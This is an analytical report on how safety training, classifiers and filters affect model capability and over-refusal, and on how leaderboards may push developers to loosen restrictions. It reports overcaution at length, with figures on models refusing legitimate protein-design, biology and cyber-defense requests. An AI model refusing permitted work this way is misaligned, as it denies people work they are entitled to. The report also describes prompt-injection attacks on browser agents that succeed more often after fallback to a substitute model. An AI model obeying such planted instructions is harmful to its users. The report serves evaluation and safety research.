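| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

AIME and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's score by 31 points and left it worse at these tests than before it learned to reason. SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered the score by 7 points.

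The loss from DirectRefusal is too large and consistent to be noise, but the loss from SafeChain is less certain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% means the model solved nine instead of twelve. Those three problems account for almost half of the drop in the average.

Huang and colleagues' results for other models cast doubt on their conclusion that a trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. On DeepSeek32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1% and lowered the GPQA score by 1 point, or two questions. On a third model, LIMO32B, it lowered the score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO32B lost capability without becoming safer, at least some of the damage must be a side effect of the training method.

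#### Unfamiliar wording

Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. Xie and colleagues tested that idea on the smaller s1.1-7B. They asked the model to rewrite the reasoning and refusals in three safety datasets in its own words, then trained it on either the original or the rewritten text. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge.

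| Safety data | Average after training on the original text | Average after training on the rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

The rewritten examples made the model nearly as safe as the originals did. With DirectRefusal, for instance, an average of 96.3% of responses were safe, compared with 99.5% for the original text. But rewriting avoided more than three-quarters of the capability loss from that dataset. The requests were the same and the model still learned to refuse them, so most of the loss must have come from how the examples were written.

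Xie and colleagues attribute the drop in capability to the gap between the training examples and the model's own way of writing, and found that the drop grew as the gap widened. Length could also be part of the explanation, because DirectRefusal's reasoning is short and fixed, and a model asked to restate it may well write more. Training on a third version, in the model's own words but no longer than the original, would help separate the effect of length from that of writing style.

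Even with rewriting, the model lost between 9 and 16 points, a serious setback for anyone trying to reach the top of a leaderboard. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so a developer could try using far less safety data before accepting such a loss.

#### Smaller changes to the weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, offer the most direct reply to the *Safety Tax* paper. They used the same DirectRefusal examples but limited how the training could change the model. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix *W* and adds a restricted change:

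*W*′ = *W* + (α/*k*)*BA*

*B* is a tall, thin matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, α sets the size of the change, and the rank, *k*, is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. At rank 1, training a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means adjusting 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

Ordinary safety training changed most layers in many directions, with an effective rank of about 40 to 100. Because earlier research suggested that refusal depends on only a few directions, Xue and Mirzasoleiman inferred that the other changes were unnecessary and might be damaging the model's reasoning.

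Rank-1 training made three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, about as safe as full training did. Their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to their original levels. The 14B model did slightly worse on programming and the 8B model on AIME, while the 7B model improved.

The training examples still contained short reasoning, but the models could solve hard problems. Short examples alone are therefore not enough to ruin a model's reasoning, and broad changes to the weights appear to cause much of the damage.

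LoRA's protection has limits. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's simplified mathematical model, the damage grows as the rank exceeds what the new task needs, and shrinks as the old ability draws on more dimensions. The model therefore predicts that LoRA will protect a complex skill such as reasoning better than a simpler one. When the researchers tested LoRA on a language model trained to follow instructions instead of to reason, it no longer worked well. However, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports advantages for LoRA in safety training more generally, with both refusal examples and DPO.

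Low rank alone does not reliably prevent capability loss. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina and colleagues also used rank 1, and their model still lost 4.2 points on MMLU. They applied the rank-1 update to more parts of the model and trained on longer, more uniform responses, either of which could explain the different result.

#### Training on reasoning and safety together

Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of capability during training. Their method, SAVeR², mixes safety examples with mathematics, programming and general problems. At each step it compares the safety gradient with the reasoning gradient. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that would lower the reasoning score and keeps the rest.

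The paper compares one safety method with others, including training on STAR-1, on three DeepSeek reasoning models. Its capability score is the average of five tests.

| Model size | Before safety training | After STAR-1 | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9% | 43.5% | 47.4% |
| 7B | 65.5% | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| 14B | 73.4% | 68.7% | 73.8% |

SAVeR² changed the average by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, while STAR-1 lowered it by 2.5 to 4.7 points. SAVeR² also had the best average safety score at every size. On the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, SAVeR² lowered the MMLU score from 86.6% to 85.3%, so the paper's claim to have effectively eliminated the tax is slightly too strong.

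The comparison also favors SAVeR² because its training included extra practice in mathematics and programming. If that practice added 3 points and safety training removed 3, the score would not change. To isolate the effect of the safety component, a tester would give another copy of the model the same practice without it. The paper uses a baseline of this kind in its mathematical derivation, but its main results compare the finished model with the one it started from. That comparison may be more useful to a developer who wants a safe model that still scores well, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that safety training lowered the scores.

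Both this study and the one by Xie and colleagues used the STAR-1 safety data. Training on it lowered scores by 17 points for s1.1-7B and by less than 5 for the DeepSeek models. The models, training settings and tests all differed, so a published figure for the safety tax may be a poor guide to how much another model would lose, even with the same safety data.

### Changing what the model learns from

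#### Safety data during pretraining

Developers can also build safety into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They rewrote harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers, added examples of refusals, and in some versions tagged harmful text. They introduced this material at the start of training, after 20% of it, or after 60%, using only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

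Sam and colleagues found no obvious loss from introducing the safety material earlier. The model that had it from the beginning scored highest, averaging 37.2% on seven capability tests, while the other three averaged 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1%.

This is weaker evidence than it might seem that safety treatment doesn't reduce capabilities. Every model had some safety treatment, so there was no untreated model for comparison. Some of the tests were also too hard to reveal a loss. On CommonsenseQA, the models scored between 19.7% and 22.9%, and guessing among its five answer choices would score about 20%.

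The two models differed most clearly on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The model that had the rewritten material from the start scored 12.7%, and the one trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. This difference accounts for most of the gap between their averages. It fits the idea that filtering removes facts that rewriting can preserve, although the two models' training text differed in other ways.

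#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot provided a much larger example of removing knowledge when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its Kimi blog describes as a "3T-class" open-weight model (roughly three trillion parameters). *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

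The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the new Kimi model still kept about five-sixths of its improvement over the previous one, which scored 33%. Most of the ability that the test measures apparently came from general programming and reasoning skill, or from material that the filter missed.

Moonshot had good reason to change the training data instead of relying on a classifier. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, but a gap in the model's knowledge remains at least until someone trains it further.

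A gap in a model's knowledge looks like any other weakness on a leaderboard. When Kimi K3.1 Pro fails a task because it lacks the knowledge, the log contains no refusal, and its strict, fallback and answered-only scores all fall. Unlike a score lowered by a classifier, these lower scores accurately measure what the model can do.

The two hacking scores don't show whether other skills declined too. Removing attack material could also make a model worse at finding bugs or securing a server. Testing both versions on ordinary programming and defensive security would show how precisely Moonshot chose the material to remove.

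### Why ELBench's correlation does not show a cause

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the remaining approach and compares scores across models. It tests models for use in education, scoring general capability on 894 questions and safety on 1,000, along with practical teaching and broader educational judgment. Across nine models, the safer ones tended to be slightly less capable, with a correlation coefficient of −0.35 between safety and general capability on a scale from −1 to 1.

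With only nine models, that correlation is very uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.82 to 0.41, so the true correlation could be zero or even moderately positive. The result also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The correlation is −0.11 without Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the highest capability score and the lowest safety score, and −0.68 without the two models built for education.

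A stronger correlation would still not show that safety training lowers capability, because the models differ in many other ways. The developer's country matters a good deal in this sample. Part of the safety test covers content sensitive in Chinese schools. The three American models refused 40–50% of the requests that a model should refuse according to the benchmark, while three of the four general-purpose Chinese models refused at least 94%. The gap between the two groups was 29 points wider on region-specific content than on content harmful everywhere.

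Two of the American models also had the highest general scores, and competition mathematics accounts for much of the variation in those scores. These facts would produce a negative correlation even if safety training did not reduce capabilities. The opposite error is also possible, because a wealthy developer might spend more on both safety and capability. Its models would then lead on both even if safety training had lowered their capability scores by several points.

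ELBench contains one comparison that controls for most of this, between the education model InnoSpark-235B and its safety-trained variant, Safe-InnoSpark. The safety score rose from 78.0% to 87.6%, and the general score fell from 74.2% to 68.0%. On 894 questions, a 6-point fall is nearly three standard errors. This comparison is better evidence of an alignment tax than the correlation, although it comes from one model and one training method.

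InnoSpark's teaching score was 87.5% before safety training and 87.3% after it, which also casts doubt on Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that refusal training makes models less open in ways that hurt their teaching. Safety and practical teaching had a correlation of −0.83 across the nine models. The teaching section has only 45 tasks, too few to detect a small change, but if refusal training explained most of that correlation, InnoSpark's score should have dropped by much more than 0.2 points.

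## Checking what the restrictions do for safety

The losses in rank and capability described so far are worth accepting only if the restrictions prevent harm. Testers cannot establish that by counting refusals, because a system can refuse often and still refuse the wrong requests. They have to measure both how often it refuses legitimate requests and how often it helps with harmful ones.

### Two error rates and Youden's J

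The benign refusal rate, *B*, is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. The harmful compliance rate, *H*, is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines them. It is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of benign requests refused:

J = (1 − *H*) − *B*

A system that refuses everything has a J of 0, because it refuses 100% of both harmful and harmless requests. A system that answers everything or refuses at random also scores 0. A perfect system scores 1, and a negative score means that the system refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The formula still works if a model steers a harmful request toward something safe without refusing outright, because the model has not fulfilled the request.

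Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 gives both rates for the same weights in two settings. Through the developer interface, with no system prompt, the model fulfilled 5.33% of harmful requests and refused no benign ones, which gives a J of 0.947. On claude.ai, with the site's system prompt, it fulfilled 0.47% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones, so J rose to 0.992. The prompt removed most of the harmful answers and added few refusals of benign requests. With the prompt, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 also fulfilled fewer harmful requests and refused more benign ones.

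These figures leave out the production classifiers, which Anthropic switched off for the test. They also depend on strict grading. Many of the answers that Anthropic counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

J gives the two error rates equal weight and doesn't account for how common harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. One system fulfils 10% of harmful requests and refuses no benign ones, while another fulfils no harmful requests and refuses 10% of benign ones. Both have a J of 0.9. In a million requests, the first fulfils 100 harmful ones, and the second refuses 99,900 benign ones. Which system is better depends on how much damage those 100 answers could do, so a tester should publish both rates along with J.

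### RefusalBench: why the refusal rate misranks models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) asked 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design, five times each. The questions came in sets of three, which involved the same kind of work on different proteins. The benign version was about a human protein with no safety flags. The borderline version was about a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use version (one with both legitimate and harmful applications) was about a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls.

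Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers also wrote 15 separate prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, because they serve a harmful purpose and no medical or defensive one. The table gives J for eight of the models, calculated once for each definition of a harmful request.

| Model | Overall refusals | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Should-refuse refused | J, dual-use | J, should-refuse |
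|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
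| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Ranking these models for safety by refusal rate gives a different order from ranking them by J. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, but it refused nearly everything, including harmless questions, so its J is close to that of Llama 3.3, which refused almost nothing. Grok 4.20 had only the seventh-highest refusal rate but the highest J under both definitions.

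Other models' ranks depend heavily on the choice of definition. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth on the dual-use version of J to second on the should-refuse version, while GPT-5.4 Mini drops from fifth to 16th. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because telling apart questions with the same wording is harder and, they argue, more relevant to biosecurity. But the dual-use questions still describe legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which could also be a first step toward a treatment, so answering it is not necessarily wrong. The should-refuse version is closer to a true harmful compliance rate, although its 15 prompts are too few for fine comparisons.

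Classing every reply as a refusal or an answer also hides the many partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 16% of dual-use questions in full and another 64% in part. A partial answer might leave out the dangerous details or include them after a warning, so someone has to read it to find out.

#### The access path and the weights

Anthropic's four models had about 21 times the odds of refusing compared with other companies' models, after adjustment for task type and risk level. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 78, because there were so few models. Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to the access path, meaning everything between the user's request and the reply, including any filters, and caution against treating it as a property of the weights.

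The evidence for that reading is fairly good. On the 15 should-refuse prompts, every Anthropic refusal was marked as filtered content. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on whether to refuse in only 6 of 703 matched trials, as one would expect if the same filter decided for both. Rewording the system prompt changed the overall refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies.

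A J measured this way therefore describes a model as one provider served it on a particular date. This also explains how Claude models could refuse a third or more of *RefusalBench*'s benign questions while Anthropic reports benign refusal rates near zero for its newer models. Anthropic tested without the production classifiers, and its questions covered 16 policy areas instead of concentrating on protein design.

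#### What happened when Anthropic tightened its restrictions

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 33% to 77%. Of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were benign and two were borderline. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration with no safety improvement. The added refusals clearly hinder researchers, but the test could not have shown a safety improvement, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and should-refuse prompt. A stricter filter might still catch disguised requests that Opus 4.6 would answer, but the test included none.

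The online leaderboard for *RefusalBench* has since added Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of benign questions and still refused all the dual-use ones. Its J on the should-refuse definition was 0.43, compared with 0.23 for Opus 4.7. The maintainers had to replace two of the three models that judged the replies, so small differences from the May results may be due to the new judges.

### BioSecBench-Refusal: hazards that the wording does not reveal

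Obviously harmful requests are an easy test of a filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents two kinds of biology task. The 61 Routine tasks came from published research but contained alarming words, such as the name of a toxin. The 46 Red-Team tasks looked ordinary but hid a hazard that an agent could find only by analyzing an attached file. The researchers ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on each task.

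Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks, which would make J negative. This result is less bad than it seems, because Wintermute and colleagues use the Routine tasks to measure how strict a system is and do not present them as perfectly safe. A developer could reasonably decide to refuse some of them.

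The correlation between the two refusal rates, 0.91, is more informative. Systems that refused more concealed hazards also tended to refuse more legitimate work, as one would expect if they were mostly reacting to technical vocabulary. Providers' filters caused most of the refusals, before the agent had examined the data. For GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

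Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of Red-Team tasks, up from 13%. The researchers see this as a sign that agents could find real threats if they had more room to reason. However, GPT-5.5's own refusals of Routine tasks also rose, to 20%, so it was refusing more tasks of both kinds and its judgment didn't clearly improve. Filters blocked so many runs that the researchers had few decisions by the agents themselves to analyze.

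Models can sometimes recognize a concealed purpose. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' biological skills, included a task whose prompt hid its harmful aim. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. This was only one task, however. Its text described the work the agent had to do, so a model could infer the risk from the request, whereas in the Red-Team tasks the evidence was in a data file.

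### Refusals in a cyber defense competition

Computer security has the same problem, because defenders study the tools that attackers use. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study of 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional testers. All the requests came from defenders, and models refused 12.2% of them outright.

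| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 2.72 times as often when a request contained security terms such as "exploit" or "payload". Campbell concludes that models react to vocabulary more than to intent. The comparison alone does not prove this, because requests with those words may also ask for riskier work. A second test gives stronger evidence. When the researchers removed statements that the user had authorization from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The task had not changed, so those statements apparently made refusal more likely.

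It is less obvious how a model should treat a user's claim to have permission, because anyone can type one. In its safety tests, Anthropic counts it as a fault when a model accepts a claim of authorization that it can't verify. Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims more readily than Opus 5 did. A model that ignored them would satisfy Anthropic's test and would also avoid the penalty that the competition study found. To let real defenders do more, a provider has to verify them outside the conversation, as Anthropic does for customers who apply for Mythos. Campbell likewise recommends making authorization a signal in the system instead of text in a prompt.

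The competition study contains no requests from attackers, so it can measure the benign refusal rate but not J. A model that answered every request would get a perfect result, so using the study alone as a target would reward removing all restrictions. Similarly, a test made up only of harmful requests would reward refusing everything.

### How fallback can make the product less safe

When a classifier passes a flagged request to a substitute model, the product's safety depends on how the substitute responds. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallback scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, although Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights. "Aligned" here covers both refusing to help with misuse and avoiding harmful actions that nobody requested.

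The measurement came from an automated audit of about 720 simulated scenarios. One model played an investigator who tried to draw out bad behavior, and another scored the results. Fable 5.1 ran with all its classifiers and its usual substitutes, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers. When one of its other classifiers intervened, it blocked the model and no substitute took over.

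Anthropic's explanation is that the substitutes answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused on its own. For example, suppose the main model fulfils 3% of harmful requests, the substitute fulfils 5%, and the classifiers flag 90% of all harmful requests.

- With no classifiers, the harmful compliance rate is 3%.
- If the classifiers block flagged requests, only the remaining 10% reach the main model, and the rate is 0.1 × 3% = 0.3%.
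- If flagged requests go to the substitute, the rate is 0.3% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.8%.

In this example the classifiers work well, yet the product fulfils more harmful requests than it would without them. As earlier results showed, fallback gives a higher benchmark score than blocking, but it also removes some of the protection.

A higher compliance rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. The substitute models are less capable, so their answers may be less useful to an attacker. Anthropic also says that, at scores this low, the audit mostly measures willingness to give slight help. Mythos 5.1 also did slightly worse on prohibited hacking, because it lacked the cybersecurity classifiers. The comparison therefore combines the effects of which classifiers ran and what happened after they intervened. Running Fable 5.1 twice with identical classifiers, once with fallback and once with blocks, would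 separate these effects.

#### Attacks on the user

Fallback can also affect users who have done nothing wrong. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, to turn the agent against its user. Anthropic tested agents that use a browser, with the protections against such attacks switched off, and 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. A substitute model had taken over in about 16% of the attempts, including 21 of the 29 that succeeded. The success rate was therefore about 12% after a fallback and under 1% otherwise.

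In a coding test, the stronger of two automated attackers succeeded only against the substitute, and failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attacks that set off the classifiers may have been more dangerous than the rest, which would make the substitute look weaker than it is. On another benchmark, which used a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was almost the same against the substitute (0.06%) and Fable 5.1 (0.07%). In the browser test, no attack succeeded when Anthropic's full browser protections were on.

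The choice of substitute therefore affects safety as well as capability. These results are for version 5.1, and a tester could repeat the comparison with version 5.2.

### Can over-refusal fall without more harmful compliance?

A developer can always refuse fewer benign requests by refusing fewer requests of every kind. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, but this does not show whether harmful compliance changed. The stronger claim is that better training or filters can reduce either error, refusing benign requests or complying with harmful ones, without increasing the other.

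#### Safe completions

OpenAI's attempt began with an inconsistency in its reasoning model o3, which fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a blunter request for the same information. Training had made the model's refusals depend on the apparent intent of the question, which a user can easily disguise.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained models to judge the safety of their own answers instead. A model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its responses, each response earns

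reward = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the rules has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to help as far as the rules allow, whereas a reward for correctly refusing gives it no reason to do more than refuse.

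OpenAI tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled comparison used two models that differed only in the style of their safety training. The model trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, about equally safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful. Its remaining mistakes were also less severe. OpenAI saw a similar pattern when it compared o3 with GPT-5, though those two models differ in many other ways.

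The controlled pair is good evidence that developers don't face a fixed trade-off between the two errors. But Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over safe responses, so the two models' averages cover different sets of answers, a weakness shared by answered-only scores. They also measured helpfulness, which is related to the benign refusal rate but not identical to it.

Later tests of OpenAI's models show how a filter can hide such progress, since better training doesn't help when the filter blocks a request before it reaches the model. GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5, refused 58% of the benign questions in Weidener and colleagues' test. Wintermute and colleagues found that about 10 in 11 of the model's refusals of Routine tasks came from the filter.

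Safe completions also complicate scoring. On the 15 should-refuse prompts, Weidener and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal when a program found a strong refusal phrase near the start. A harmless overview with no such phrase would count as compliance. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on those prompts was 10.7%, but it may have given dangerous help less often than that low rate suggests. To measure the harmful compliance rate, a grader has to assess what each answer would enable someone to do.

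*ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but tries to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive. That could make a refusal less frustrating, but if the model still refuses the same requests, the benign refusal rate should stay the same.

#### Training on both sides of the line

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured both errors while teaching Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse political manipulation but still answer ordinary political questions. Training on refusals alone cut harmful responses on three general safety tests from 26.26% to 0.14%. It also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%. Together, these figures give a rough J that fell from 0.72 to 0.26. The result would have looked nearly perfect if only harmful responses had been reported.

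The researchers then added pairs of similar prompts, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. J, the difference between the two refusal rates, rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

Harmful compliance still rose by about half, from 8.12% to 12.28%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the change prevents about seven wrong refusals for each extra harmful answer. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, it prevents about 6,900. That tradeoff would be easy to accept for a chatbot that might write a manipulative slogan, but much harder for a model that might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

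Other results suggest that both errors can fall together. López-Ávila and colleagues cite an earlier method, ThinkSafe. The same base model trained with it reportedly gave harmful responses at an average rate of 5.6% on the same three tests and refused 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions. In their own tests, the untrained model did worse on both, at about 26% and 2%. Among Anthropic's models on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 had lower rates of both errors than Opus 5. A model that gets better at telling harmful requests from safe ones can reduce both errors, whereas one that only becomes stricter or more lenient tends to reduce one and increase the other.

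### Real misuse and what a refused user can get elsewhere

A low harmful compliance rate means that a system refuses most of the harmful prompts in a test, but it does not measure how much harm those refusals prevent. Researchers write most of these prompts, and a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

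Someone who gets an answer is also still far from causing harm. Wintermute and colleagues point out that misuse in biology would take many exchanges with a model and feedback from laboratory work, and that refusal is only one barrier. Others include the screening of DNA orders, oversight by research institutions and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. A restriction could have a large effect at a step where these other barriers are weak, but hardly any where they would have stopped people anyway.

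The benefit of a refusal also depends on what other help the attacker can get. Suppose an attacker would succeed 2% of the time with a model's help and 1.5% of the time with other tools. Refusing lowers the chance of success by half a percentage point. Assuming the attacker had no alternative would put the reduction at two points, four times too high.

*RefusalBench* offers some evidence that people can turn to other models when one refuses. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only 1.3% of the prompts that models should refuse. But the test didn't measure whether their answers were correct or useful. A strong model's refusal can still serve a purpose when a weak model answers, particularly if the strong model could supply knowledge that is hard to find.

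Campbell argues that defenders face a constraint with no equivalent for attackers. This is true only to the extent that attackers have good alternative models, and where they do, many defenders can use those models too. A wrong refusal then does less harm, but a correct one also prevents less. However, an attacker planning for months has time to switch models, while a student in the middle of a simulated attack may not.

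Developers can test on more realistic requests by sampling their own traffic. Anthropic did this to check how often Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked defensive coding, and used a model to decide which sessions were purely defensive. Such a sample has a realistic mix of requests, but it does not show what blocked users did next.

An experiment using a safe stand-in task could directly estimate how much a restriction withholds after people have looked for help elsewhere. Researchers would randomly give participants the restricted model, the unrestricted model or neither, and let all of them use anything else that is publicly available. The estimate would be the difference in success between the restricted and unrestricted groups. The results of the third group would show how much people can do without either model.

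## Judging whether rankings push developers to loosen restrictions

A developer whose model ranks lower because of refusals could raise its rank by making it refuse less. Showing that developers do this is harder than measuring how much refusals lower a model's rank. A company that relaxes a filter may want a better rank, but it may also be responding to complaints, using a more accurate classifier or acting within limits set by a government.

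### The argument and a worked example

The worry about rankings rests on four steps:

1. Restrictions lower a model's rank.
2. A higher rank brings users and money.
3. Each developer therefore gains by loosening its restrictions, whatever its rivals do.
4. If every developer loosens, their ranks stay roughly where they were and misuse rises, so they would all have preferred that none did.

Two developers face a prisoner's dilemma if each earns more by loosening restrictions, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both loosen than when both stay strict. Suppose developers A and B each earn 10 when both are strict. A developer that loosens alone takes 3 in sales from the other, and each developer that loosens also costs both companies 2 because misuse damages trust in the whole industry. A developer that loosens alone then earns 11 while the other earns 5, and if both loosen, each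 earns 6.

| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 11 |
| **A loosens** | A 11, B 5 | A 6, B 6 |

If B stays strict, A earns 11 by loosening and 10 by staying strict. If B loosens, A earns 6 by loosening and 5 by staying strict. A does better by loosening in both cases, and so does B, so they end up with 6 each instead of the 10 each they would have earned by both staying strict. The table leaves out the harm to victims of misuse, so the full loss is larger.

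In this example, loosening restrictions changes a developer's earnings by *t* − *c*, where *t* is the sales it takes from its rival and *c* is its share of the damage. Because *t* is 3 and *c* is 2, the developer gains 1 and so has an incentive to loosen. Anything that lowers *t* − *c* by more than 1 removes that incentive.

Fewer false positives would lower *t*, because a developer whose strict model rarely refuses harmless questions has few lost points to recover by loosening its restrictions. Some lost points would remain, because benchmarks also contain questions that developers intend their models to refuse, such as those on advanced virology.

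Buyers who value safety would also lower *t*, since a developer that loosened its restrictions would lose some of them. This effect is strongest for risks that buyers bear themselves, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page. A company choosing a coding assistant has much less reason to pay for a model that won't help a stranger attack a hospital.

Liability would raise *c* by making a developer pay for harm to outsiders. It works less well when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model, or when the damage would exceed everything the developer owns.

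A rule could fine any developer that loosened its safeguards, or forbid loosening them. It has to cover both companies, because if it held only B to strict safeguards, A would loosen its own and earn 11 while B earned 5.

The table also treats the choice as a single decision, whereas developers release models every few months and can respond to each other. Suppose each stays strict until the other loosens, and then loosens permanently. Loosening first earns 11 once and 6 in every later round, instead of 10 every time. If a developer values each round at a fraction δ of the previous one, staying strict pays when

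10 ≥ 11(1 − δ) + 6δ,

which means δ must be at least 0.2. Even a fairly impatient company would then stay strict, provided it could tell what its rival was doing. That may be difficult, because a model blocks fewer requests both when its developer accepts more risk and when its classifier gets more accurate.

### How well each step holds

How far a restriction lowers a model's rank depends on the leaderboard. Counting refusals as failures sharply lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond but hardly changed its score on the broader Vals Index. A developer has the most to gain from loosening restrictions if its customers look at science and security scores that count refusals as failures.

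The link from rank to revenue has the least evidence. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says it is addressing customer feedback about price, data retention and safeguards. It also reported at the launch of Fable 5 that early customers had run their own tests. Companies that test models themselves need a public ranking less than an individual developer who is choosing a model in an afternoon.

Comparing models with nearly tied ratings is one way to measure how much a higher rank helps a model gain users. Arena ratings often differ by less than their margin of error, so which of two close models ranks higher is largely luck. If models that narrowly take first place later gain more users than models that narrowly miss it, the rank itself is probably the reason.

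Refusals can also drive users away without affecting any leaderboard. Someone whose session stops halfway through a task may try another company's model. Changing how leaderboards score refusals would not remove this pressure on developers to loosen restrictions.

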